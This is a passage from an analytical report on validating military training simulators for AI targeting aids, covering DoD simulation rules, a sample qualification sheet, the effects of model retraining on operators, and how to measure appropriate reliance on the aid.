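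Instruction 5000.61 is broad enough to include trainers for learned systems, though it doesn't address them specifically. It covers simulations that support the department's processes, products and decisions, and it defines simulations to include live, virtual and constructive elements. But it sets no tolerances and no date for retesting, and it requires the services to match the effort to the risk. That flexibility makes sense for a rule that also covers war games and medical models, but it means that two trainers for the same aid could meet very different standards. It also lets one service buy, use and approve the same trainer, whereas an airline can't approve its own simulator.

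### Stricter rules for tests

The Department of Defense sets more demanding rules in Manual 5000.102, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation*, which took effect on December 9, 2024. The manual covers simulations whose results replace live data in a weapon's operational or live-fire tests. The agencies that run those tests approve the simulations.

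A simulation may be valid under some conditions and not others, so the manual requires the plan to state the range of conditions. Testers may not validate a simulation with the data its developers used to build it. They have to calculate in advance how much data they need, and should collect it so that they extrapolate as little as possible. Where no live data exist, they may be unable to approve the simulation at all.

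A classroom trainer falls outside this manual unless testers also use its results. The F-35's Joint Simulation Environment serves both purposes, for example.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on the same day and covers tests of AI-enabled weapons themselves. It focuses on models that learn from labeled examples and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. Testers have to assess whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. They also need test data that the developers never see.

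The manual also mentions user training. Simulations that supplement live data in a weapon's evaluation must follow Instruction 5000.61 and Manual 5000.102, and these simulations may include an environment that developers and testers share with trainers. Some of the stricter evidence would therefore also cover an Army trainer, but only if it were built on the same environment that testers use. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list that includes changes up to July 2026, shows no change to either manual.

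| | Part 60 | Instruction 5000.61 | Manual 5000.102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The FAA | An authority that the service assigns | The agencies that run operational and live-fire tests |
| Main evidence | Flight-test data, set tolerances and pilots' judgment | Whatever criteria suit the intended use | Live data and statistical analysis, by condition |
| Fixed retest interval | Yes | No | No |
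| Trainer for a targeting aid | Not covered | Covered | Covered only if its results replace live test data |

The services could close most of the gap without a new law. They could apply the evidence rules of Manual 5000.102 to trainers that run a recognition model, and have a test agency, instead of the office that buys the trainers, approve them.

### An illustrative qualification sheet

The following sheet describes an imaginary tank gunnery trainer that runs an infrared aid's own recognition model on rendered imagery. The numbers are judgments, and no military has adopted them.

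| Task | Reference data | Test | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operate the console and engage a correctly labeled target | Measurements from the real vehicle | Compare the controls and the delay before a box appears | Same controls; no more than 0.02 seconds of extra delay |
| B. Decide when to check the aid, on clear afternoons and at dusk | 600 pairs of real and rendered scenes for each condition | Compare how often the model misses a target | The 95 percent interval for the difference stays within 5 points in the afternoon and 10 at dusk |
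| C. Find partly hidden vehicles that the aid misses, on clear afternoons | 480 pairs, including at least 72 real misses | Failure overlap and share of artifacts | Lower end of the 95 percent interval for overlap above 50 percent; artifacts at most a third of rendered misses |
| D. Reject a wrong label on a civilian truck | Recordings of 60 real errors, with the aid's saved output | Ten experienced gunners view each clip without the label | Keep only clips in which at least eight identify the truck |

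The rest of the sheet would read:

- Sponsor: the commander of the gunnery school. Approval: the Army's operational test agency.
- Versions: trainer software 3.2, recognition model 4.1.
- Range for tasks B and C: targets between 500 and 2,000 meters away, at the two zoom settings used in the tests.
- Excluded: rain, snow, fog, night, decoys, and any vehicle type missing from the reference data. Instructors may use scripted errors in these conditions if they tell trainees afterwards.
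- Expiry: after 12 months, or as soon as anyone changes the recognition model, the camera's processing or the renderer.

Task B has a tighter tolerance in the afternoon because the aid misses few targets then. If it misses 4 percent of targets in the field, a 10-point tolerance would let the simulated aid miss up to 14 percent in the trainer. Trainees would learn to distrust the aid in the conditions where it works best. Even a 5-point tolerance is generous, because it would allow a miss rate of 9 percent, more than double the rate in the field.

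For task C, at least 45 of the 72 real misses (62.5 percent) would have to recur on the rendered copies. This is well above the threshold because a sample of this size leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 44, the lower end of the interval would fall just below 50 percent.

Task D uses recordings, so its test doesn't depend on the renderer. It is also the closest equivalent to a pilot's subjective test, because it relies on the judgment of experienced gunners.

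Even this short sheet needs 1,680 pairs of scenes, and it covers only two kinds of light. Airlines avoid repeating similar work because engineers use one set of flight-test data to check every simulator of an aircraft type. An army could use the same pairs to check every trainer that simulates a particular aid.

### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Part 60 works well partly because aircraft change slowly. A simulator that the FAA approved before May 31, 2016 can generally keep its original standards as long as it still meets them. When aircraft software is updated, the sponsor can keep using the old reference data for a test if the manufacturer can explain why the update doesn't affect that test. Developers can seldom give such an explanation for a retrained neural network. Training it on more pictures of snow may change millions of its parameters, which may also change its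 outputs for sunny scenes.

The rule against simulators that are correct only at the test points is also harder to enforce, because nobody can calculate what a recognition model will do between two tested scenes. The best substitute is probably for the approving agency to keep its own pairs of scenes secret, as testers do with their data under Manual 5000.101, and draw new ones at each evaluation. This would catch a renderer that the contractor had tuned to known scenes, but it wouldn't cover every scene between the tested ones.

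No one can write a complete list of conditions to test. According to Manual 5000.101, AI models commonly have "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on the systems around them and on operating conditions. The Department of Defense says methods and tools for assessing such systems are still emerging. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. Similarly, a trainer could pass every test while trainees learn little from it.

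An army can seldom measure enemy vehicles before a war. Part 60's interim approval for new aircraft offers a partial model for simulating them. A sponsor can start with the manufacturer's predictions, checked against a limited set of flight tests, and the approval normally ends after two years. An army could grant similar short approvals for simulated enemy vehicles based on intelligence estimates. But unlike an airline, which eventually receives final data, the army may not get them until a war has started, so the interim approval would become permanent unless someone enforced an expiry date.

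### Approving tasks instead of whole simulators

Supporters of qualification can answer much of this by pointing out that the FAA, the European rules and the Pentagon all tie approval to particular tasks or uses, so nobody has to show that a trainer is right about everything. A targeting trainer with no snow data can still qualify for finding partly hidden vehicles on clear afternoons. Waiting for a complete list of conditions would leave operators without useful practice.

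Approval by task works well for conditions that someone can name and exclude, but less well for conditions nobody thought of. If the model fails on vehicles covered in mud, and the team tested only clean ones, the sheet will list as approved a task that the trainer gets wrong. Approval by task also doesn't solve retraining, because a new model can change the errors in every approved task at once.

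Approving a trainer only for tested conditions also leaves the risk that operators will apply what they learned outside those conditions. A gunner who has practised only in clear weather may have to fight in snow, and may feel prepared because the trainer was officially approved. If the team tests only conditions that are easy to film, the trainer will be approved for the tasks for which operators least need a simulator.

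A course should start from the tasks operators will face in combat and mark which of them the trainer can teach. If a unit needs to learn ten tasks and the trainer qualifies for four, the training plan should still list the other six, along with the recordings, scripted errors or live exercises that will be used to teach them. Trainees should know which conditions they have never practised with the real model.

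## Keeping the trainer current when the model is retrained

The sheet for the imaginary gunnery trainer expires as soon as anyone changes the recognition model. Developers will want to change the model often, to fix errors or add a new enemy vehicle, so a trainer that matches the weapon when it opens may not match it a few weeks later.

### Simulators that fell behind their aircraft

Older simulators had the same problem. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit Report on the Operation and Modification of Flight Simulator Training Devices* (1991) covered 63 simulators that had cost about $1.1 billion, and found that the services weren't modifying simulators at the same time as the aircraft. New software for the Navy's F-14A trainers was up to two years late, which left gaps in the simulation of electronic warfare and enemy weapons. The main cause was that money for the simulators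 came later than money for the aircraft, or not at all. For one helicopter trainer, the Navy had funded $4.6 million of a $14.9 million upgrade. The auditors couldn't tell how much this had harmed the crews' training.

Training can lag even further behind when an army rushes equipment into service. *Analysis of System Training Impact for Major Defense Acquisition Programs (MDAPs)* (Brooks, Ciavarelli and colleagues, 2012) describes the Husky, a vehicle-mounted mine detector. Work on its training began a year after the Army deployed it, and the training took three years to reach full effectiveness.

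Running the weapon's own software doesn't remove the delay, as the F-35's Joint Simulation Environment shows. *F-35 Lightning II*, the fiscal 2025 report from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), says engineers began fitting the simulator with its version of the jet's 30R08 software in August 2024. They expected formal approval for operational tests in fiscal 2027, at least two years later. At Nellis in Nevada, the Air Force planned to open up to 12 F-35 simulator cockpits in late 2025 with an older version, 30S02, although the jets had started to receive software newer than that in September 2021.

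Negative training starts as soon as the simulator begins to differ from the aircraft, Maj. Gen. Marke Gibson of the US Air Force told Congress, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Pilots can at least notice a missing function, but when developers retrain a recognition model, the console looks the same and only the model's errors change.

### How a better model can surprise its operators

Suppose retraining raises an aid's accuracy from 90 to 92 percent. The new model fixes 5 percent of cases but gets 3 percent wrong that the old one got right. For 1,000 labels, that gives:

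| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 870 | 30 (newly broken) | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 (fixed) | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Operators who knew the old model's weak spots perfectly would have checked those 100 labels and caught every error. If they checked the same 100 after the update, half of their checks would be unnecessary and they would miss 30 errors. The crew and the aid together would perform worse than before, even though the aid has improved.

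Operators learn the conditions in which a model tends to fail rather than individual failures. A retrained model may get some cases wrong that the old one got right. If most of these involve the same condition, such as vehicles next to sun-warmed walls, operators need to know. They can't do much about errors scattered thinly over all conditions, and don't need new habits for them.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested such an update on paid online workers. An AI assistant judged whether each of 150 objects was defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also forgo the money and have the game work out the answer. The assistant was right 80 percent of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers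 had to learn where the assistant failed, for example on blue squares.

Halfway through the experiment, an update raised the assistant's accuracy to 85 percent. Workers earned more if the update only removed errors. If it also added errors on objects the assistant had previously got right, they did worse than workers who received no update. The workers learned after every object whether they had been right. Gunners seldom get that feedback, so they would probably take longer to relearn where an aid makes errors.

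Bansal and colleagues also defined a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. In the example, the score is 870 / 900, or 96.7 percent. When they retrained models that predicted repeat offending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, the scores ranged from 40 to 76 percent. Those updates were unusually large, though, because the old models were trained on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000.

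Retraining can change which cases a model gets wrong, even when the training data stay the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in the random numbers they started from. Both were right on 78.3 percent of test images, but they differed on 10.4 percent. If half of those differences are negative flips, meaning images the old copy got right and the new one gets wrong, replacing one copy with the other introduces errors on 5.2 percent of images without improving overall accuracy.

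Developers can reduce this. Yan and colleagues trained a new network to stay close to the old one's outputs, especially on images the old one got right. In one test, newly broken cases fell from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the error rate rose only from 30.3 to 30.5 percent. *RAGFlip* (2026) mentions a later method that blends the old and new models' internal numbers, and *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes another that sets a limit on newly broken cases during training. A military could write such a limit into the developer's contract.

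Later studies also suggest that small updates call for as much caution as large ones. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that language model updates with smaller gains caused more errors on cases the old model had handled correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new model can also lose resistance to deliberate manipulation, so an enemy disguise that failed against the old version might work against the new one. None of this research used infrared targeting models.

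Weapons with ordinary software have similar setbacks. The Patriot's PDB-8 software at first seemed worse than its predecessor at telling friend from foe, according to DOT&E, and the Army changed the software to correct this. In fiscal 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on the F-35's 30R08 software, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. Engineers can usually trace such a fault to a piece of code, but a retrained network has no such piece to repair, and another round of training may again change which errors it makes.

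Operators probably won't notice on their own that the model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), 252 people looked for matching faces in a collection of American Civil War portraits. A face-recognition system suggested candidates, and after each search people judged whether its model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.9 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, although the older model returned an average of 378 faces and the newer one only 20. The portrait usually changed between searches, which made the judgment harder, but the scenes a gunner sees also change all the time.

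### How far the trainer falls behind

If the weapon gets a new model every 6 weeks and the trainer gets an update every 24 weeks, the trainer matches the weapon for the first 6 weeks after each update. It is then one version behind for 6 weeks, two versions behind for the next 6, and three versions behind for the last 6. It matches the weapon a quarter of the time and is (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 4 = 1.5 versions behind on average.

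This assumes that the trainer gets each update on the day the model comes out. If testing and approval take 6 weeks, the update is already one version behind when it arrives, so the trainer never matches the weapon and is 2.5 versions behind on average.

The operators are even further behind. Even if the school's trainer is up to date, a gunner who goes into combat 30 weeks after training will use a model five versions newer than the one they trained on.

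The six-week interval is an assumption, because the US military doesn't appear to publish how often it retrains the models in fielded weapons. Retraining can be quick. The 4th Infantry Division needed only a week to train its model on range targets. Aircraft software updates are much slower. DOT&E's *Assessment of Post-IOT&E F-35 Block 4 Operational Testing* says that the program office extended the F-35's software cycle to 12 months, beginning with 30R08 in December 2021. That version still wasn't in service 45 months later. A trainer updated every 24 weeks could keep up with annual releases fairly well, but not with a division that retrains its own model before each exercise.

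### Ways to keep up

The first step is to send each new model to the trainers in the same software release as the weapon, but this does not by itself keep the lessons current. Patriot's modernized trainers run the weapon's operational software, according to the manufacturer's training lead in Halldale's *Modernize the System*. An earlier Patriot classroom trainer, which the Army used from 1983 to 2006, ran the weapon's tactical software too, as Brooks and colleagues note. The lessons still fell behind the weapon's upgrades, and the crews in the 2003 shootdowns had not learned to question the weapon's labels.

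A new recognition model also invalidates the evidence that the trainer is realistic, because scripts, error models and replays all reproduce the old model's errors. Staff can update these by running the new model on stored recordings, as long as they kept the camera's original signal and not just compressed video. Each version of the model needs its own test of failure overlap.

Testers should also run every version on a fixed set of recordings to see which errors are gone and which are new. The set should include many scenes that the old model got right, as well as its known failures. In the example, a set of only the old model's 100 failures would show errors falling by half and would miss all 30 new ones. If the new model fails on 30 of the 900 scenes that the old model got right, a sample of 300 of those scenes would reveal about 10 of the new failures.

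Once testers know what has changed, operators need a brief notice of the changes. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested ways to present such changes. In their experiment, 280 people corrected a program that played a simple game, and 211 of them could then choose between the old and updated versions. Some saw both versions play the board they had just corrected, while others saw a board on which the versions' scores differed most. When the update had made the program worse overall, 42.0 percent of the first group chose correctly, compared with 72.7 percent of the second.

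The game was far simpler than gunnery, but the result suggests showing gunners a few clips in which the old and new models clearly disagree. A notice that the new model "finds more vehicles under netting but misses more beside sun-warmed walls" is also more useful to them than one that it is "2 points more accurate". The notice should include how common each change is, because clips chosen for contrast will make the changes look bigger than they are.

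Operators don't need a new course for every version. The military could use measured changes in the model's performance to decide when they do, as in the table below. A large change is one in which the error rate in one condition moves by more than 5 percentage points, doubles or halves. These thresholds are judgments, and testers would need enough recordings in each condition to tell a real change from chance.

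| Result on the fixed recordings | What happens to the new model | What operators get |
|---|---|---|
| No large change in any condition | Release it | A short notice |
| Errors fall a lot in some conditions and rise a lot in none | Release it | A notice with clips, and new drills at the next refresher so that they stop rejecting good advice |
| Errors rise a lot in a condition where operators trust the aid | Hold it, unless a commander needs the fixes now | A drill before they use it, or an order to check every label in that condition until they have had one |
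| A new kind of error that endangers civilians or friendly troops | Hold it until developers fix the error or the crews can catch it reliably | A drill and a test |

### The cost of waiting

Holding back every update until crews have practised with it can be dangerous in war, even though it would be safest for training. If the enemy starts painting trucks in a pattern that defeats the aid, operators would have to find them without it while waiting up to 24 weeks for the next trainer update. The Patriot release that had trouble identifying friend or foe was also supposed to reduce false tracks and improve combat identification, both central problems in the 2003 shootdowns. DOT&E eventually found it at least as effective as its predecessor, but "long-standing shortfalls" in training remained, so delaying the release until the Army had fixed them could have meant a very long wait.

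Whether to wait depends partly on how well operators handle the old model's errors. If they catch a share *c* of those errors, and at first none of the errors the update introduces, then in the example they miss 100 × (1 − *c*) errors before the update and 50 × (1 − *c*) + 30 after it. These are equal when *c* is 0.4. Operators who catch more than 40 percent of the old errors do better with the old model until they have learned the new one's weak spots, while those who catch fewer do better with the new model immediately. A surprise update therefore does the most harm to well-trained crews. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but a commander may care far more about a strike on civilians than about a missed truck.

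A reasonable compromise is to release routine improvements together every 24 weeks, at the same time as the trainer's update, and to send urgent fixes immediately with a notice. Operators would then usually have to relearn the aid's weak spots once in that period instead of four times.

### Terrain and target libraries

The trainer's maps and vehicle models also go out of date. DEVCOM Soldier Center calls keeping terrain models current "cumbersome and resource intensive", because the models are static while the real world changes. It aims to update them fully within 48 hours, or partly within 4. If a real field has burned but the simulated one hasn't, a gunner may hardly notice, but the recognition model has to detect tanks against a different background.

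Armies also add netting and armor to their vehicles during a war, and new drones appear. The U.S. Army's *CPE ST3 announces 'Army Training Verse' Innovation Prize Challenge* (July 2026) offered $450,000 in prizes for faster ways to turn engineering data into simulations. One of the four challenges is to build reusable models of drones, including hostile drones. The prizes should help most with the Army's own equipment, because the Army can get the design files for it but rarely has them for enemy vehicles. A file that describes a vehicle's shape also doesn't show how warm its engine gets.

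A new map or vehicle model can change the simulated aid's errors just as a new recognition model can, so staff should test each change separately. Suppose a new map and a new recognition model arrive in the same week, and the aid's miss rate at dusk falls from 36 to 20 percent. Running the old recognition model on the new map would show how much of the drop comes from the map. That part may exist only in the trainer, so operators shouldn't expect it in the field.

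## Measuring whether trained operators rely on the aid when they should

A simulator can match the current model and pass every technical test without improving operators' decisions. To find out whether decisions improve, evaluators have to watch what operators do when the aid is right and when it is wrong, first in the simulator and then with the real weapon. Asking operators how much they trust the aid is much easier, but their answers are a poor guide to how they use it.

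### What operators say and what they do

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 aviators at the US Army's aeromedical laboratory run four tasks at once on a computer, including tracking a target and monitoring systems. The aviators could hand any task to automation that was about 70 percent reliable in some five-minute trials and 90 percent in others. Their answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how long they left the automation on, and they used it about as much when it was less reliable. Aviators who felt busier were more likely to accept a prompt to switch it on.

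An older experiment found a closer link between trust and use. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, reports that the two rose together in a simulated command post, but that high task load weakened the connection. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, conclude more generally that trust guides reliance but doesn't completely determine it. A course evaluation can still include questions about trust, since the answers may help explain a result, but a change in trust isn't a result in itself.

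Trust questionnaires can miss a large difference between two aids. Wilson, Long and colleagues, in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, had 22 qualified Army drone operators fly a one-hour mission in the Army's own simulator while an aid reported enemy armored vehicles. The aid was 90 percent accurate for half the operators and 70 percent accurate for the rest, yet two standard questionnaires showed no difference in trust between the groups. On a single separate question, operators with the better aid reported being more willing to believe it over themselves when unsure. The researchers also recorded how operators used the aid, which would have been more informative, but they published no results for it.

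### Three operators with the same aid

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. An evaluator therefore needs to measure how often the operator accepts correct advice and how often the operator rejects wrong advice.

Suppose three operators each classify the same 100 objects as military or civilian. The aid labels 80 of them correctly, and an operator who rejects its label chooses the other one.

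| Operator | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | All labels accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100 | 80 |
| B | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 | 84 |
| C | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 68 |

Operators B and C both accept 80 percent of the labels, which matches the aid's reliability, but C rejects a fifth of the correct labels and a fifth of the wrong ones. C is therefore no better than chance at telling them apart, and would do better by accepting every label. An evaluator who looked only at the average acceptance rate would consider both operators well calibrated.

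The table doesn't show what the operators would have answered without the aid. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer already agrees with the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on it. Testers can ask for a first answer before the label appears, but this changes the task, because a real targeting aid shows the picture and the label together. It makes sense to ask for first answers in some drills and, in the others, to compare the operators with a group that works without the aid.

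In the study of West Point cadets by Kahn and colleagues, the rate at which cadets switched to a wrong answer depends heavily on which trials are counted. They did so in 3.9 percent of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right. On trials with wrong advice, the adjusted rate was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

The 45 percent or so for rejected correct advice is also a share of all these trials. The advice was right about half the time, so this would mean cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

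### Sensitivity and bias

Signal-detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they choose one of them. For a targeting aid, the "signal" is a wrong label. Let *H* be the share of wrong labels the operator rejects and *F* the share of correct labels the operator rejects. Sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Operator B rejects 60 percent of wrong labels and 10 percent of correct ones, which gives 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. Operator C rejects 20 percent of each and gets 0.

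Bias describes how readily the operator rejects labels in general. Researchers use two measures of it:

*β* = exp(−*z*(*H*) × *d*′ + *d*′² / 2)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

A higher *β* or *c* indicates that an operator is more reluctant to reject labels. Operator B has a *β* of 2.2 and a *c* of 0.51. Operator C accepts four labels in five but has a *β* of 1, which suggests no reluctance. This is because *β* is always 1 when sensitivity is zero, however often the operator rejects labels. C's *c* of 0.84 correctly shows the reluctance.

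Operator A never rejects a label, so *d*′ can't be calculated directly because *z*(0) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases. This gives A a *d*′ of about 0.5, although A has shown no ability to tell wrong labels from correct ones, because the correction raises the rejection rate more for the 20 wrong labels than for the 80 correct ones. Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts along with *d*′.

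The best level of bias depends on how often the aid is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the ideal *β* equals the odds that the aid is right, which are 80 to 20, or 4, so B rejects labels a little too readily. If accepting a wrong label does four times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the ideal *β* falls to 1, and B should reject more. If the aid is right 98 percent of the time and all mistakes are equally harmful, the ideal *β* rises to 49. An operator who moves from a drill full of errors to the field, where the aid errs less often, should therefore become less suspicious but retain the sensitivity developed in training.

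### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Counting the wrong labels an operator accepts can lead an instructor to the wrong remedy. Suppose another operator accepts 73 correct labels and 18 wrong ones, and scores 75. This operator would have scored 80 by accepting every label, but an instructor who saw that most of the mistakes came from accepting wrong advice might urge more suspicion.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, deal with this by splitting the lost points into two parts. They compare four scores:

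- *R*₀, from always following whichever is better, the aid or the unaided person
- *R*, the best possible score for someone who makes perfect use of the available information
- *R*ᵐ, the best possible score for someone who has to follow the aid as often as the operator did
- *S*, the operator's actual score

Reliance loss comes from following the aid too often or too rarely, and equals (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀). Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, and equals (*R*ᵐ − *S*) / (*R* − *R*₀).

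The full method needs each operator's first answers, but a simplified version works for A, B and C. Suppose 20 of the 100 pictures contain a clue that contradicts the aid's label, such as wheels on a supposed tank. The label is wrong in 16 of those 20 pictures and in 4 of the other 80. A perfect user would reject the 20 labels with a clue, accept the other 80, and score 16 + 76 = 92. An operator who always follows the aid would score 80, so an operator can gain at most 12 points by using the clues.

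| Operator | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | To start rejecting some labels |
| B | 0% | 67% | More practice with the clues |
| C | 0% | 200% | To learn the clues from the beginning |

A warning that the aid makes mistakes might help A, but it would not help C, who already rejects the right number of labels.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three published experiments and found that this distinction matters in practice. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but nearly all of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that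 even a perfect user would have gained little from adding human judgment. A weapon training simulator has the same problem if its pictures contain no clues that an operator could use.

The method's weak point is *R*, because someone has to estimate what a perfect user could achieve. Every infrared picture is different, so a computer can always find a rule that fits one set of pictures perfectly and fails on the next. Guo and colleagues suggest grouping similar cases and checking the estimate on data that wasn't used to make it.

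### How many errors a test needs

An operator who catches 16 of the aid's 20 errors has a catch rate of 80 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 58 to 92 percent, too wide to tell whether the operator is weak or strong. If the aid errs in 2 percent of cases, the operator must work through about 1,000 cases to encounter 20 errors.

Comparing two courses requires a larger sample. Testers need about 80 of the aid's errors per group to have the usual 80 percent chance of distinguishing a course whose graduates catch 80 percent of errors from one whose graduates catch 60 percent. If the aid errs in 2 percent of cases, that means about 4,000 cases per group. This estimate is optimistic because it treats every decision as independent, when one gunner who misunderstands how the aid performs at dusk may make the same mistake ten times.

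Testers can use harder scenes, as in drills, to get more errors, and then weight the results by how common each condition is in the field. They should also publish the results for each condition.

They should also vary how busy the operator is, because a score from a quiet exercise is a poor guide to performance in a busy one. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) estimated people's rates of correct detections and false alarms at four workloads, using two-minute rounds. The results roughly matched a simple model in which each case takes 12 seconds to check. In that model, a person can check ten cases in a round, so if there were 15, five would not be properly checked.

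### Studies with target-identification aids

For more than 20 years, researchers have studied how people use automated target identification, often with students as participants. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), for example, reports three studies run at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Several recent studies used military participants.

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested 81 Australian officer cadets. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon and watched 12 video clips in which a stranger approached a colleague and took out an object, such as a rifle or a camera. Each clip had a correct label, an incorrect label or no label, and the cadet decided whether to shoot.

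The labels made no significant difference. Because the first 54 cadets could see the objects clearly, the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for the other 27. Correct decisions fell from 78 to 69 percent, but the labels still had no significant effect. With only 27 people in that round, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

A test that contained only wrong labels would have made the cadets' indifference to the aid look like good judgment. In the clear version of one scene, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 percent when the stranger carried a rifle but only 32 percent when the stranger carried a camera, which the researchers attributed to the camera's unusual shape. Correct labels could have prevented many of the mistaken shots at the stranger with the camera if the cadets had paid attention to them.

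The West Point study used an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had run on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser, human or AI, was described as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested adviser is sensible, but the experiment can't show that it helps, because the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description.

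| Study | Participants | Experience with the task | Did it test training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 22 US Army drone operators | Qualified operators in the Army's own simulator | No |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian officer cadets | 10 had operated a remote weapon | No |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets and 702 civilians | Five practice trials | No; the groups differed in much more than training |
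| Gardony and colleagues | 36 US soldiers | Soldiers, but in a game-like task | No |

Of the four studies, the one by Wilson and colleagues is closest to a real operator's job, but it was meant to develop a method for later research. The West Point cadets take courses that cover AI, which may explain why they did better than the public. But they also made fewer mistakes in the practice trials, and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. None of the four studies randomly assigned people to different training and then compared how they used the aid, so none can show what a course would add.

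### From simulator score to field behavior

A transfer test checks whether people who practised in a simulator do better with the real weapon than similar people who didn't. Testers randomly assign whole crews rather than individuals, because crew members learn from each other, and later compare the crews on a range with the real sensor and aid. The people who score the crews shouldn't know which training each crew had.

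The choice of comparison groups can change the conclusion. In an invented example, the simulated aid errs mostly in rain, while the real aid makes 10 errors in rain and 40 at dusk.

| Training | Errors caught in the simulator | On the range, in rain | On the range, at dusk | All errors on the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with errors | 85% | 8 of 10 | 14 of 40 | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| Same hours, aid never wrong | 45% | 4 of 10 | 16 of 40 | 20 of 50 (40%) |
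| No simulator | 50% | 5 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Comparison with the third group shows that both kinds of simulator practice made crews worse, an effect called negative training. Testers who compared only the first two groups would miss this and conclude that practising with errors helps. They would also miss it if they relied on simulator scores, because the crews with the best scores performed worst at dusk.

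The aid makes few errors in live exercises. If it errs once in 50 vehicles and each gunner meets 30, each group would need more than 130 gunners to produce 80 errors. Exercise staff can add errors by hiding a box or changing a label on the operator's screen, using weapons that can't fire. They should do this in conditions where the real aid fails, or they will repeat the simulator's mistake of showing errors where the real aid doesn't make them. Commanders should tell crews beforehand that some exercises will include planted errors, without saying which, because crews who discover the tampering may stop believing the aid altogether.

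A test on the last day of a course mostly measures what people remember from that week. Testers could repeat it with new scenes after one, three and six months. But a retest that reveals errors also teaches the crew, so some crews should take their first retest only after six months.

If developers retrain the model before the retest, a lower score may come from the model's new errors rather than from operators' forgetting. The title *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* describes the same kind of dependence on the model. Testers can separate the two causes by using the old model for the retest, then testing the new one separately.

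### Tests for false confidence

An operator is falsely confident when their confidence exceeds their performance. The simplest test is to ask crews before the range exercise what share of the aid's errors they expect to catch, then compare that with the share they do catch. Suppose that in the example above, crews trained in the simulator with errors expect to catch 80 percent and crews without simulator practice expect to catch 50 percent. The first group catches 44 percent, which makes it 36 points too confident, and the second catches the 50 percent it expected. The simulator has lowered performance by 6 points and raised confidence by 30.

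Testers can also ask the operator how sure they are of each decision, then compare their average confidence with the share of decisions that were correct. They have to do this separately for each condition. In the earlier worked example, an aid made 40 errors in 100 detections when targets were as warm as their background, and 10 errors in the other 900. An operator who accepted every label and was always 95 percent sure would seem well calibrated overall, because 95 percent of the decisions would be correct, but only 60 percent would be correct when targets were as warm as their background.

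| Condition | Average confidence | Correct decisions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally warm | 95% | 60 of 100 (60%) | 35 points too confident |
| All other conditions | 95% | 890 of 900 (98.9%) | 3.9 points too cautious |
| Total | 95% | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | None |

Overall, this operator looks perfectly calibrated, but is dangerously overconfident in the one condition that matters most.

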